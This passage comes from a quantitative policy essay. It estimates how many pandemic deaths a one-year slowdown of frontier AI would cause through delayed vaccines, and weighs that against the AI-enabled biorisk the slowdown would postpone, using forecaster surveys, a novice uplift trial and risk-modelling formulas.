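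Reaching CEPI's 100-day goal would have brought the first COVID-19 vaccination forward by 232 days. If each day saves about the same number of lives, the totals in the table correspond to frontier AI providing about 1%, 7% and 36% of that gain. The 36% figure requires nearly everything to go well for AI at once, but it could still be too low if AI learns to run laboratories and factories with little human help. Earlier detection and broad vaccines would add to the 232 days, making all three shares somewhat smaller.

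## How far would a year's slowdown push back biodefense?

In the middle estimate, more capable frontier AI would provide protection about 17 days sooner in a pandemic like COVID-19. A slowdown would delay that gain, and pass-through is the length of the delay for each year of slowdown. A rule that affected only how companies develop new frontier models would probably delay biodefense by less than half a year for each year it slowed frontier AI. A full pause that also stopped work on specialized biological models could do as much harm as delaying the whole gain by a year.

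### Why vaccines need not come a year later

Vaccine developers would keep their existing models, which the frontier share already accounts for, but they would also get better at using them during the slowdown. Suppose a new model would have taken over some task in January 2028, and a year's delay pushes that to January 2029. If a team learns to do the task with an old model by July 2028, it loses only six months. Specialized biological models would also reduce the time lost if they kept improving while frontier models were delayed.

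Slow adoption, like a long trial, lowers pass-through only when something else would have held up the work anyway. Drug approval may be such an obstacle. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. He expects AI to produce many more candidates, which would overload regulators unless they change how they work. If regulators were overloaded, candidates designed a year earlier would spend much of that year in a queue. Emergency vaccines skip the queue, so this matters most for vaccines and drugs developed before an outbreak. Amodei also wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity or the best dose, and they could work on that during a slowdown.

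Project managers call this kind of waiting time slack. If an AI model would be ready s months before everything else a project needs, and the model comes d months late, then

delay to the project = d − s, or zero if s is larger than d

With eight months of slack, a year's delay in AI holds the project up by four months.

### What the proposals of 2026 would stop

The proposals range from a short wait before companies use new models in their own research to a ban on developing advanced AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several options in between. The strictest is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, whose press release appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

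| Proposal | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| Amodei, September | How fast frontier companies improve their models, while training continues |
| Amodei, November | Use of a much more capable new model for frontier AI research, for the first 60 to 90 days |
| AI Futures Project, computing minimums | Frontier companies' own research, by reserving about 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research |
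| AI Futures Project, age limit | AI research that uses models trained less than about nine months ago |
| AI Futures Project, temporary pause | All training of new models by frontier companies |
| Sanders and Casar | All advanced AI development, until a new federal department has rules in place |

Amodei hopes that a slower pace would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His waiting period, which Lifland quotes in full, covers only work to improve "future frontier AI models." Vaccine design falls outside it, so vaccine developers wouldn't need an exemption. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period that exempts safety and security research.

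Two of Amodei's other principles could affect biologists more. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, one would let the government block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and the other would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. A model that failed a safety test would be unavailable for vaccine research too.

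The AI Futures Project doesn't mention an exemption for science. Its rules apply only to frontier companies, so the nonprofit Arc Institute, which led the development of Evo 2, could continue its work. Google is a frontier company that also makes biological models such as AlphaGenome. Under the computing minimums, it could train them only with the roughly 5% of its computing power left for research. Under the temporary pause, it couldn't train them at all, because it would have to use all its computing power to serve customers or leave it idle.

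The age limit is harder to interpret because auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, and they might include using a new model to write code for a protein-design tool. Amodei's wording avoids this problem because a protein-design tool is not a frontier model.

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence. A summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks, which would exclude a model that only predicts protein structures. But according to the press release, the bill would also ban any AI capable of destroying humanity. The press release mentions no exemption for science, and in it Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons. A specialized model good enough at designing viral genomes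 for vaccines might also have that capacity.

The bill's pause would last until the new department has been set up and has written its rules, so it has no fixed length. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's chances improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but are still poor. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators, and Democrats will have 56, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

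Some researchers want any slowdown to explicitly protect existing uses of AI. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing AI puts benefits such as new cures at risk. Their follow-up with colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposes limits that would begin only when automated AI research passed a danger threshold. Companies would then move resources from the riskiest research to making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. If some of those resources went to health agencies and vaccine developers, biodefense could improve faster during the slowdown than without it.

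### How much would each rule delay frontier AI?

The length of a required waiting period can differ greatly from the delay it causes. Lifland estimates this delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, assuming that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a company's models.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
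|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The waits add up because each generation of AI helps to build the next. By contrast, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a single training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's research continues during the wait. Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate.

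These are medians of very wide ranges, and they describe milestones in AI, not biology. The model doesn't represent vaccine trials or factories. It also assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Someone who doubts that would expect a waiting period to have less effect.

None of these measures comes close to a year's delay. A cap on research computing might. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so companies would lose less ground than the size of a cut suggests. If the computing power used for research grows g-fold each year, cutting it by a factor of k sets a company back by

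ln k / ln g years

If computing power grows fourfold a year, halving it delays progress by six months. By one estimate, AI companies use less than 40% of their computing power to serve customers. If research uses the other 60%, cutting its share to 5% is a twelvefold reduction, which would delay progress by about 1.8 years. The delay could be longer, because companies with less computing power for experiments would also discover better methods more slowly.

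Requiring companies to hold new models back for longer before release, which ChinaTalk considers, would have the reverse effect. AI capabilities would keep growing at nearly the same speed inside the companies, but biologists would get each model later. Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. A hold like that makes vaccine developers wait four months unless the company gives them early access, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-Rosalind to CEPI. Under a waiting period for AI research, by contrast, CEPI could get a new model before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it.

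If the United States slowed down alone, Chinese models would also limit the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. After that, vaccine developers willing to use Chinese models would have better AI than the paused American models. Those Chinese models might still be more than a year behind where American AI would have been, because Chinese companies now learn a great deal from American models. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States today, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American models so closely.

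### Why the delay could be longer than a year

Biologists train their models on the same kinds of chips as AI companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments have leverage over frontier AI because it needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Using that leverage could also hurt biologists, depending on whether governments limit chip production or what frontier companies do with their chips. Limiting production would raise prices for everyone. Making frontier companies spend less on training would free up chips to serve customers, and biologists might pay less.

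The most drastic measures could cut biologists off even from existing AI models. The AI Futures Project says that in an international pause with no preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. No estimate of the frontier share includes the resulting loss of access to existing models. Fist and colleagues worry that a public backlash could lead to broad bans on new data centers, which would also make computing power scarcer for science.

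A pause could also last longer in practice than the law required if investors and researchers left, but there is little evidence that investors would leave. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the morning its six-week delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day. A year in which no company could train a new model would worry investors far more than a six-week delay at one company. Some of the researchers who left might go into biology, which would help biodefense.

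However, companies could make up some of the lost time after a pause. The AI Futures Project expects them to keep finding more efficient ways to run their models, and warns that they might stockpile training data. After a long international pause, unused computing power could lead to very fast progress. If companies made up four months, a year's pause would delay frontier AI by only eight.

### An example for a narrow rule

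Suppose limits on AI research delay frontier AI by a year, while specialized models and funding for biodefense continue as before. Suppose also that a quarter of the gain from frontier AI depends only on the new models, so it would arrive a year late. The models could be six months late without delaying another quarter of the gain, and two years late without delaying the remaining half, which also needs trials, factories or money that will not be available sooner.

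| Delay to frontier AI | Delay with no slack | Delay with 6 months' slack | Delay with 2 years' slack | Weighted average | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 0 | 1 month | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 12 months | 6 months | 0 | 4.5 months | 0.38 |
| 3 years | 36 months | 30 months | 12 months | 22.5 months | 0.63 |

A year's delay therefore sets biodefense back by about four and a half months. The fractions behind this estimate are judgments. It seems reasonable to assume that other obstacles would hold up half of the gain, because CEPI has secured less than a third of the money it needs for 2027 to 2031, and the Bundibugyo vaccines waited months for trials after developers had designed them. If only a quarter of the gain had two years' slack and half had none, a year's delay would set biodefense back by about seven and a half months, a pass-through of 0.63 instead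 of 0.38.

The first row approximates the effect of a 60–90-day waiting period, assuming it delays the AI that biodefense needs by as much as the AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Slack absorbs most of a short delay but a much smaller share of a long one, so pass-through rises with the length of the slowdown.

### An example for a full pause

Now suppose a government stops all advanced AI development for a year, including specialized biological models. Restarting takes another three months, so both kinds of AI come 15 months late. With the same slack as before, the first quarter of the frontier gain comes 15 months late, the second quarter comes nine months late, and the remaining half comes on time, for an average delay of six months.

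The pause also postpones protection that doesn't depend on frontier AI. Suppose better specialized models would make vaccines available another 17 days sooner, and the pause also delays this gain by six months. Losing both gains for six months is as bad as losing the frontier gain alone for 12 months, so pass-through per year of pause is 1.

If the government exempted specialized models from the pause and they kept improving, only the gain from frontier models would be delayed. In this example, pass-through would fall to 0.5, halving the pause's harm to biodefense. The exemption would need conditions for models that could design dangerous viruses, since those models could add to the risk that the pause was meant to reduce.

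## How much pandemic risk does frontier AI itself add?

The AI progress that helps defenders could also help someone cause a pandemic, so we have to subtract the deaths that a slowdown prevents from the deaths it causes by weakening defenses. As with the frontier share, we count only the risk from models more capable than today's. Forecasts of this added risk imply anywhere from a few thousand expected deaths a year to several hundred thousand or more, depending mostly on how well safeguards work and how many people one such pandemic would kill.

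### What forecasters expect

Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI, so the estimates rest on judgment. The largest survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

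The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, this means the forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was still 0.3% in a second survey, which began after o3 had reached that level. The second survey asked different people, some of whom may not have known about o3's score. But its question was slightly broader, also covering outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the median. People seem to react more strongly to a test score they are asked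 to imagine than to one that a model has achieved. If o3's score did raise the risk, a slowdown now would not lower it again.

In the first survey, the institute also asked about safeguards. Assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models private and made their safeguards harder to get around, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

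### What happened when novices tried it

Parry and colleagues ran their survey to accompany an experiment by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The experiment had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the process of making a virus.

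Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

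Some results suggested that AI helped modestly. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range again included the possibility of no benefit. Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

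The trial is weak evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving and people are getting better at using them. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory training. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

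The result still surprised most forecasters. The median forecast in the second survey was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk for 2028 and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 5% succeeded without AI and 25% with it. The forecasters thought this unlikely and predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

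So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found that much of the research was speculative or had weak methods. A randomized trial is far better evidence, but no one has run a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### What AI companies say about their own models

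Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the extremely specialized experts the team would otherwise need.

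In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections, according to its Transparency Hub. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 also fell short of CB-2, but it was much less sure than with earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, points out that the evaluations depend heavily on human labor. That makes them hard to repeat for every new model.

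OpenAI has a similar system. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" in biological and chemical risk, the level OpenAI uses for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Companies apply these classifications as a precaution when they can't rule out that a model has the ability. The classifications therefore don't give a probability of an attack or contradict the trial, which also tested models about a year older.

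They do suggest that a slowdown could still postpone risks from later models, though the companies have already released models that they treat as able to help novices. Later models might help novices more, but the larger change would be a model that helps skilled teams make new weapons. The novice trial and the forecasts based on it don't cover such teams, so researchers know least about the risk that a slowdown would be most likely to postpone.

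### From probabilities to deaths

To turn these forecasts into expected deaths, we need to know how many people an epidemic would kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a middle estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 would kill around 20 million.

| Forecast for 2028 | Annual risk without and with the change | Added deaths a year, 2.5 million per epidemic | Added deaths a year, 20 million per epidemic |
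|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best virology team | 0.3% and 1.5% | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% and 1.25% | 24,000 | 190,000 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.3% and 0.4% | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| AI makes novices five times as successful | 0.3% and 0.7% | 10,000 | 80,000 |

These forecasts include accidents as well as attacks, at least in the second survey, where Parry and colleagues counted laboratory leaks as human-caused.

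Righetti estimated the deaths directly, but only for attacks by individuals and very small groups. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, he thinks expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work put the rise at 2,000 to 8,000.

Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the middle of a range from 1,200 to 305,000. Expected deaths depend on the average, which is higher because the top of the range is so far above the middle. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (symmetrical when measured in multiples), the average is between 40,000 and 80,000. The same adjustment raises the 2,000 to between 7,000 and 9,000. The added risk would then be about 35,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, instead of the 12,000 that his central figures give.

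Some forecasts imply much larger numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers pandemics from genetically engineered pathogens, whatever technology makes them possible. In a scenario based on superforecasters' answers, each person's annual chance of dying in one is 0.002% now and 0.0041% from around 2038. For 8 billion people, expected deaths would rise from 160,000 a year to about 330,000. In a scenario based on subject experts' answers, expected deaths start at 600,000 a year and grow roughly sixfold, an increase of about 3 million a year.

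The totals are so high largely because forecasters see some chance of pandemics far worse than any on record. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 3%. Spread over about 80 years, the superforecasters' estimate alone comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year. Only part of this risk would come from frontier AI, and only part of that from models more capable than today's.

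About 20,000 deaths a year seems a reasonable middle estimate of the risk such models would add. This is above the 10,000 from the novice scenario, which leaves out skilled teams, and below the adjusted figure from Righetti, who assumes no new safeguards. The true value could be 2,500 if safeguards work well, or more than 200,000 if AI makes a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 much more likely.

### Would slowing frontier AI postpone the danger?

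Jason Kaelber, who uses AI to engineer biological molecules, argues in War on the Rocks that the most important tools for biological design are specialized models, which cost a fraction of what frontier models do and are harder to slow down. He expects AI's near-term dangers to resemble those of natural pandemics and older weapons programs, because current tools can modify existing viruses but can't invent wholly new ones. He therefore considers the ability to counter known viruses the core of defense.

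If Kaelber is right, R is small, but a slowdown would also cause few deaths, because specialized models can design most vaccines too. He also points out that a trained technician would still have to make any AI-designed virus. A better model would not speed up an attacker who lacks that skill, just as it would not speed up a vaccine developer waiting for a factory. Kaelber expects automated laboratories to become more common in the 2030s, which could remove this obstacle.

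The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026), thinks AI surely raises the risk of pandemics. He compares it to having a tutor instead of only a manual. He cites five cases in which, according to Anthropic, researchers used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. He adds that nobody knows whether the researchers meant to build weapons or how many other cases went unnoticed. He also warns that safeguards at large companies won't cover models that anyone can download.

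Tabarrok concludes that preparing for pandemics is now more valuable. He agrees that AI can speed up vaccines and treatments, but doubts that the institutions that have to deliver them will keep pace. If he is right, δ is small, because slowing AI does little harm to defenses that institutions are already delaying. An attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, so ε could be larger.

A vaccine in 100 days would be too slow for any virus, natural or designed, that spreads as fast as COVID-19 did in England in March 2020, unless restrictions held it back. At the rate cases grew then, one infection would become more than 200 million in 100 days if nothing slowed the spread. Jeff Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, worries that 100 days would be too slow for a designed pathogen. The target assumed natural outbreaks, which start among animals in one place. With a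 designed pathogen, he writes, the first sign might be patients falling ill, and it could have spread around the world by day 100. But patients falling ill were also the first sign of COVID-19, so designed pathogens are not the only ones that might be noticed this late.

A designed pathogen would be worse if someone released it in several cities at once, or if it came from outside the virus families for which developers have prepared. In either case, faster vaccines would prevent a smaller share of the deaths. Almost none of the preparations that Coller and Tabarrok suggest have to wait for a better AI model. Coller wants the government to keep factories running permanently and to test the whole system every year on an imaginary virus. He co-founded a group that promotes mRNA medicines, which would benefit from such spending. Tabarrok lists sewage monitoring, libraries of ready-made vaccines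 and trials planned in advance.

### When a delay saves lives

The earlier formula for the net cost was D × A × δ − R × ε. The first term is the protection lost, and the second is the added risk avoided. A slowdown saves lives on balance when the second is larger:

R × ε > D × A × δ

If the slowdown delays protection and danger equally, δ and ε cancel. The condition becomes R > D × A, so a slowdown saves lives if more capable AI would cause more expected deaths a year than it would prevent. A slowdown that delays protection by six months and danger by a year saves lives if R is more than half of D × A.

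The term R × ε assumes that the danger, once it arrives, never goes away. Suppose instead that AI adds 20,000 deaths a year from 2030 until better defenses end the danger in 2040, or 200,000 in all. If a year's slowdown moves the start to 2031 and the end to 2041, the total is still 200,000. If the defenses don't depend on frontier AI and still arrive in 2040, the dangerous period is a year shorter and the slowdown prevents 20,000 deaths. So the number of deaths a slowdown prevents depends heavily on whether safeguards and defenses keep advancing during it.

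### How safeguards change the result

Suppose more capable AI would save 30,000 people a year from pandemics, and a one-year slowdown delays this protection by six months. That delay would result in 15,000 more deaths. Suppose also that without a slowdown, the dangerous capability arrives at the start of 2028 and effective safeguards at the start of 2030. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the survey's figures for influenza imply 24,000 added deaths a year before safeguards and 2,500 a year after.

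| | Added deaths, 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Net effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24,000 | 24,000 | 2,500 | – |
| Slowdown, safeguards slip to 2031 | 0 | 24,000 | 24,000 | Costs 12,500 lives |
| Slowdown, safeguards still arrive in 2030 | 0 | 24,000 | 2,500 | Saves 9,000 lives |
| Slowdown, safeguards ready in 2029 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Saves 30,500 lives |

From 2031 on, all four rows have the same 2,500 deaths a year. The same slowdown can therefore cause 12,500 deaths or prevent 30,500, depending only on when the safeguards arrive. They might arrive late if companies can develop them only by studying the new models, or early if companies move researchers from improving their models to protecting them.

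The benefit of slowing down also depends on the safeguards otherwise being late. If they were ready by 2028 without a slowdown, the added risk would never exceed 2,500 deaths a year, and slowing down would again cause 12,500 more deaths. Some safeguards don't require slower AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the two kinds of safeguard in the survey, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have already sponsored a bill that would make companies do it.

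## What number comes out when the parts are combined?

With middle values for every input, a one-year slowdown in frontier AI would lead to about 12,000 more pandemic deaths. The plausible range is wide, from a few hundred to half a million, mainly because nobody knows how much faster vaccines would arrive with more capable AI. The same slowdown would also postpone some of the danger from AI. In the middle case, that would prevent more deaths than the weaker defenses would cause.

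### The inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days sooner that frontier AI brings protection | 2 | 17 | 83 | Guessed |
| Lives saved per day gained | 25,000 | 28,000 | 36,000 | Modeled |
| Yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 or worse | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | Modeled |
| Expected annual deaths | 250,000 | 1 million | 2.5 million | Modeled |
| Avertable share | 39% | 44% | 57% | Modeled |
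| Frontier share | 1% | 7% | 36% | Guessed |
| Pass-through | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1 | Guessed |

None of these inputs is a direct measurement. The number of lives saved per day comes closest, because Barnsley and colleagues fitted their model to excess deaths, but for many countries the excess deaths are estimates. The middle value of 28,000 is halfway between their results for the two schedules on which governments lift restrictions early. The avertable share comes from the same model, so using it means assuming that faster vaccines would work as well in other pandemics as in COVID-19.

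The frontier share is the number of days AI saves divided by 232, which is how many days the 100-day goal would have brought vaccination forward. A pass-through of 1 represents a full pause that also stops work on specialized biological models.

### Two ways to multiply

One way to combine the inputs is to imagine another COVID-19 and multiply the lives at stake by its probability:

lives lost per year of delay = days saved × lives per day × yearly chance × pass-through

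The middle values give 17 × 28,000 × 1.5% × 0.38, or about 2,700 lives. The low values give about 60 and the high values about 90,000.

The figure of 2,700 deaths is an average over possible futures. Suppose AI's contribution would have grown steadily over ten years, from nothing to the full 17 days. A slowdown that sets biodefense back by 0.38 years would then leave vaccines about 15 hours behind schedule throughout that decade. There is an 86% chance that no pandemic as bad as COVID-19 would strike in those ten years, in which case the delay would cause no deaths. If one did strike, about 18,000 more people would die.

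The other method, the four-factor formula, starts from the deaths expected in an average year. Its middle values give 1 million × 44% × 17/232 × 0.38, or about 12,000 lives.

| Method | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By event (another COVID-19) | 60 | 2,700 | 90,000 |
| By average (expected annual deaths) | 210 | 12,000 | 510,000 |

The two methods differ only in how many deaths a year they start with. About 14.6 million people died in the period that Barnsley and colleagues studied, and a 1.5% yearly chance of that toll gives 219,000 expected deaths a year. The average method starts with 1 million, so its result is about 4.6 times as large before rounding.

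Almost all the deaths that the event method misses are in pandemics worse than COVID-19. The method includes the chance of such pandemics but gives each one COVID-19's death toll. It also leaves out smaller outbreaks, but these add few deaths. A forum post, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, fits curves to historical records and finds that 94% of expected deaths come from outbreaks that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, or about 8 million people today.

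The answer also depends on how the event is defined. The Center for Global Development puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people at 4.2% a year, or 35% in a decade. That pandemic is smaller than COVID-19, but its probability is much higher than the 1.5% in the table. If a day gained saves fewer lives in proportion to the smaller death toll, the event method gives about 5,200 lives instead of 2,700.

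The average method better estimates the total deaths from a year's delay because it includes the worst pandemics. But it requires assuming that those pandemics are as preventable as COVID-19, and the event method doesn't.

### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time in the average method and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Lives lost at the low value | Lives lost at the high value | High divided by low |
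|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier share | 2 to 83 days out of 232 | 1,400 | 60,000 | 42 |
| Expected annual deaths | 250,000 to 2.5 million | 3,100 | 31,000 | 10 |
| Pass-through | 0.25 to 1 | 8,100 | 32,000 | 4 |
| Avertable share | 39% to 57% | 11,000 | 16,000 | 1.5 |

The frontier share matters most and is the input with the least evidence. Research on pandemic frequency could narrow the range for expected deaths, but even an exact figure would leave the answer uncertain by a factor of more than 40.

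The avertable share seems to matter least only because its range comes from one model, run under different assumptions about restrictions. Other vaccination models give much lower values.

### Other assumptions about vaccines and pandemics

Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccines saved 2.5 million lives, about an eighth of the 19.8 million in the best-known estimate. If each day gained also saved an eighth as many lives, the slowdown would lead to about 1,500 additional deaths by the average method and 340 by the event method.

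This correction is probably too large. The study of vaccination in Brazil also found far fewer lives saved in total than the best-known estimate. But it estimated that starting vaccination a day earlier would have saved 3.9 lives per million people during a severe wave, close to the 4.4 per million implied by 28,000 lives a day.

Slow factories would be a more convincing reason to lower the estimate. In another model of vaccine investments, existing factories that nobody has reserved in advance need 30 weeks to switch to a new vaccine and another 16 weeks to reach full output. Shortening development from 365 days to 100 lets rich countries vaccinate 40% of their people after 51 weeks instead of 89, and the poorest countries after 111 weeks instead of 149.

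Everyone gets vaccinated 38 weeks sooner, but for many people that is still too late. In this model, the faster vaccine prevents only 8–10% of the losses from a severe coronavirus pandemic, counting lives, economic output and schooling together. If it prevented 9% of deaths, a year's slowdown in AI would result in about 2,200 more deaths by the average method.

The event method gives a higher result if it includes a far deadlier pandemic. If a pandemic killed ten times as many people as COVID-19 and vaccines prevented the same share of its deaths, each day gained would save 280,000 lives. The yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people is about 0.12% according to the historical curves and 0.6% according to the simulations by Madhav and colleagues. If the deadlier pandemic accounts for that much of the 1.5% chance, the estimated number of lives lost to a year's slowdown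 rises from 2,700 to 4,700 using the historical curves, or to 12,500 using the simulations.

| Assumption | By event | By average |
|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 2,700 | 12,000 |
| Each day gained saves an eighth as many lives | 340 | 1,500 |
| Slow factories | 480 | 2,200 |
| Some pandemics kill ten times as many people | 4,700–12,500 | 12,000 (already included) |

With the simulated probability, one extreme pandemic is enough to close the gap between the methods. But vaccines might prevent a smaller share of deaths in a pandemic that bad. If they prevented only a quarter of the usual share, the event method would give 3,000 to 4,300 lives lost to a year's delay. On the other hand, a very high death rate could raise the share by frightening people into staying at home, which would leave more of them uninfected when the vaccine arrived.

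### Better vaccines, as well as sooner ones

More capable AI might produce a more effective vaccine, a benefit that isn't included in a count of days saved. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine with 70% efficacy would have been as valuable as one with 95% efficacy that arrived two months later. If frontier AI had a one-in-ten chance of raising efficacy from 70% to 95%, that chance would be worth about as much as getting the vaccine six days sooner.

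AI might also make it more likely that at least one vaccine works. Six COVID-19 vaccines were in large trials by August 2020. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that, given what was known then, there was a 73% chance that at least one would succeed. They use an estimate of about 14 million lives saved in the first year of vaccination. Each percentage point added to the chance of success would then save about 140,000 lives in such a pandemic, equivalent to getting vaccines five days sooner. With the lower estimate of 2.5 million lives, a percentage point would be equivalent to getting them less than a day sooner.

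Adding two percentage points and the six days for efficacy would raise frontier AI's contribution from 17 days to 33. The number of lives lost to a year's slowdown would nearly double, to about 24,000. These additions are guesses, not based on any experiment, but leaving them out would mean guessing that they are zero.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Suppose there is a 90% chance that frontier AI saves 5 days and a 10% chance that it saves 125. The most likely value is 5 days, but the average is 17. Expected deaths depend on the average, so a calculation that uses the most likely value gives less than a third of the right answer. Most of the inputs here are skewed in the same way, because a few large possibilities pull the average up.

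Multiplying averages gives the right average only if the inputs are independent. Suppose AI saves either 5 or 50 days, and pass-through is either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds for each.

| How the two inputs are related | Average of days × pass-through |
|---|---|
| Independent | 13.75 |
| High values come together | 20.5 |
| A high value of one comes with a low value of the other | 7 |

High values probably occur together. If AI became able to run laboratories and factories, it would save more days and remove some of the other obstacles that now keep pass-through low. But the deadliest pandemics may spread so fast that vaccines prevent a smaller share of deaths.

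A simulation deals with both problems. It draws a random value for each of the four inputs from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might combine 600,000 expected deaths, an avertable share of 50%, a frontier share of 3% and a pass-through of 0.3, which gives 2,700 lives. Another might combine 2 million deaths, 45%, 25% and 0.7, which gives 157,500. The average of the results is the expected number of lives lost, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. When inputs are related, the simulation draws them together, so that a high value of one makes a high value of the other more likely.

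For some distributions, a formula gives the same answer as the simulation. Suppose each input is lognormal, with its middle value as the median and a 90% chance of falling within a range as wide, in multiples, as the one in the table. The spread of each input is then

σ = ln(high / low) / 3.29

where 3.29 is the width of the central 90% of a normal distribution in standard deviations. If the inputs are independent, their values of σ² add up, and

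average = median × e^(σ²/2)

The total σ² is 1.96, of which 1.28 comes from the frontier share, 0.49 from expected deaths, 0.18 from pass-through and 0.01 from the avertable share. This makes the average about 2.7 times the median, or 33,000 lives. Capping the shares and pass-through at 100% lowers the average to about 31,000. There is a 90% chance that the cost is between about 1,200 and 120,000 lives.

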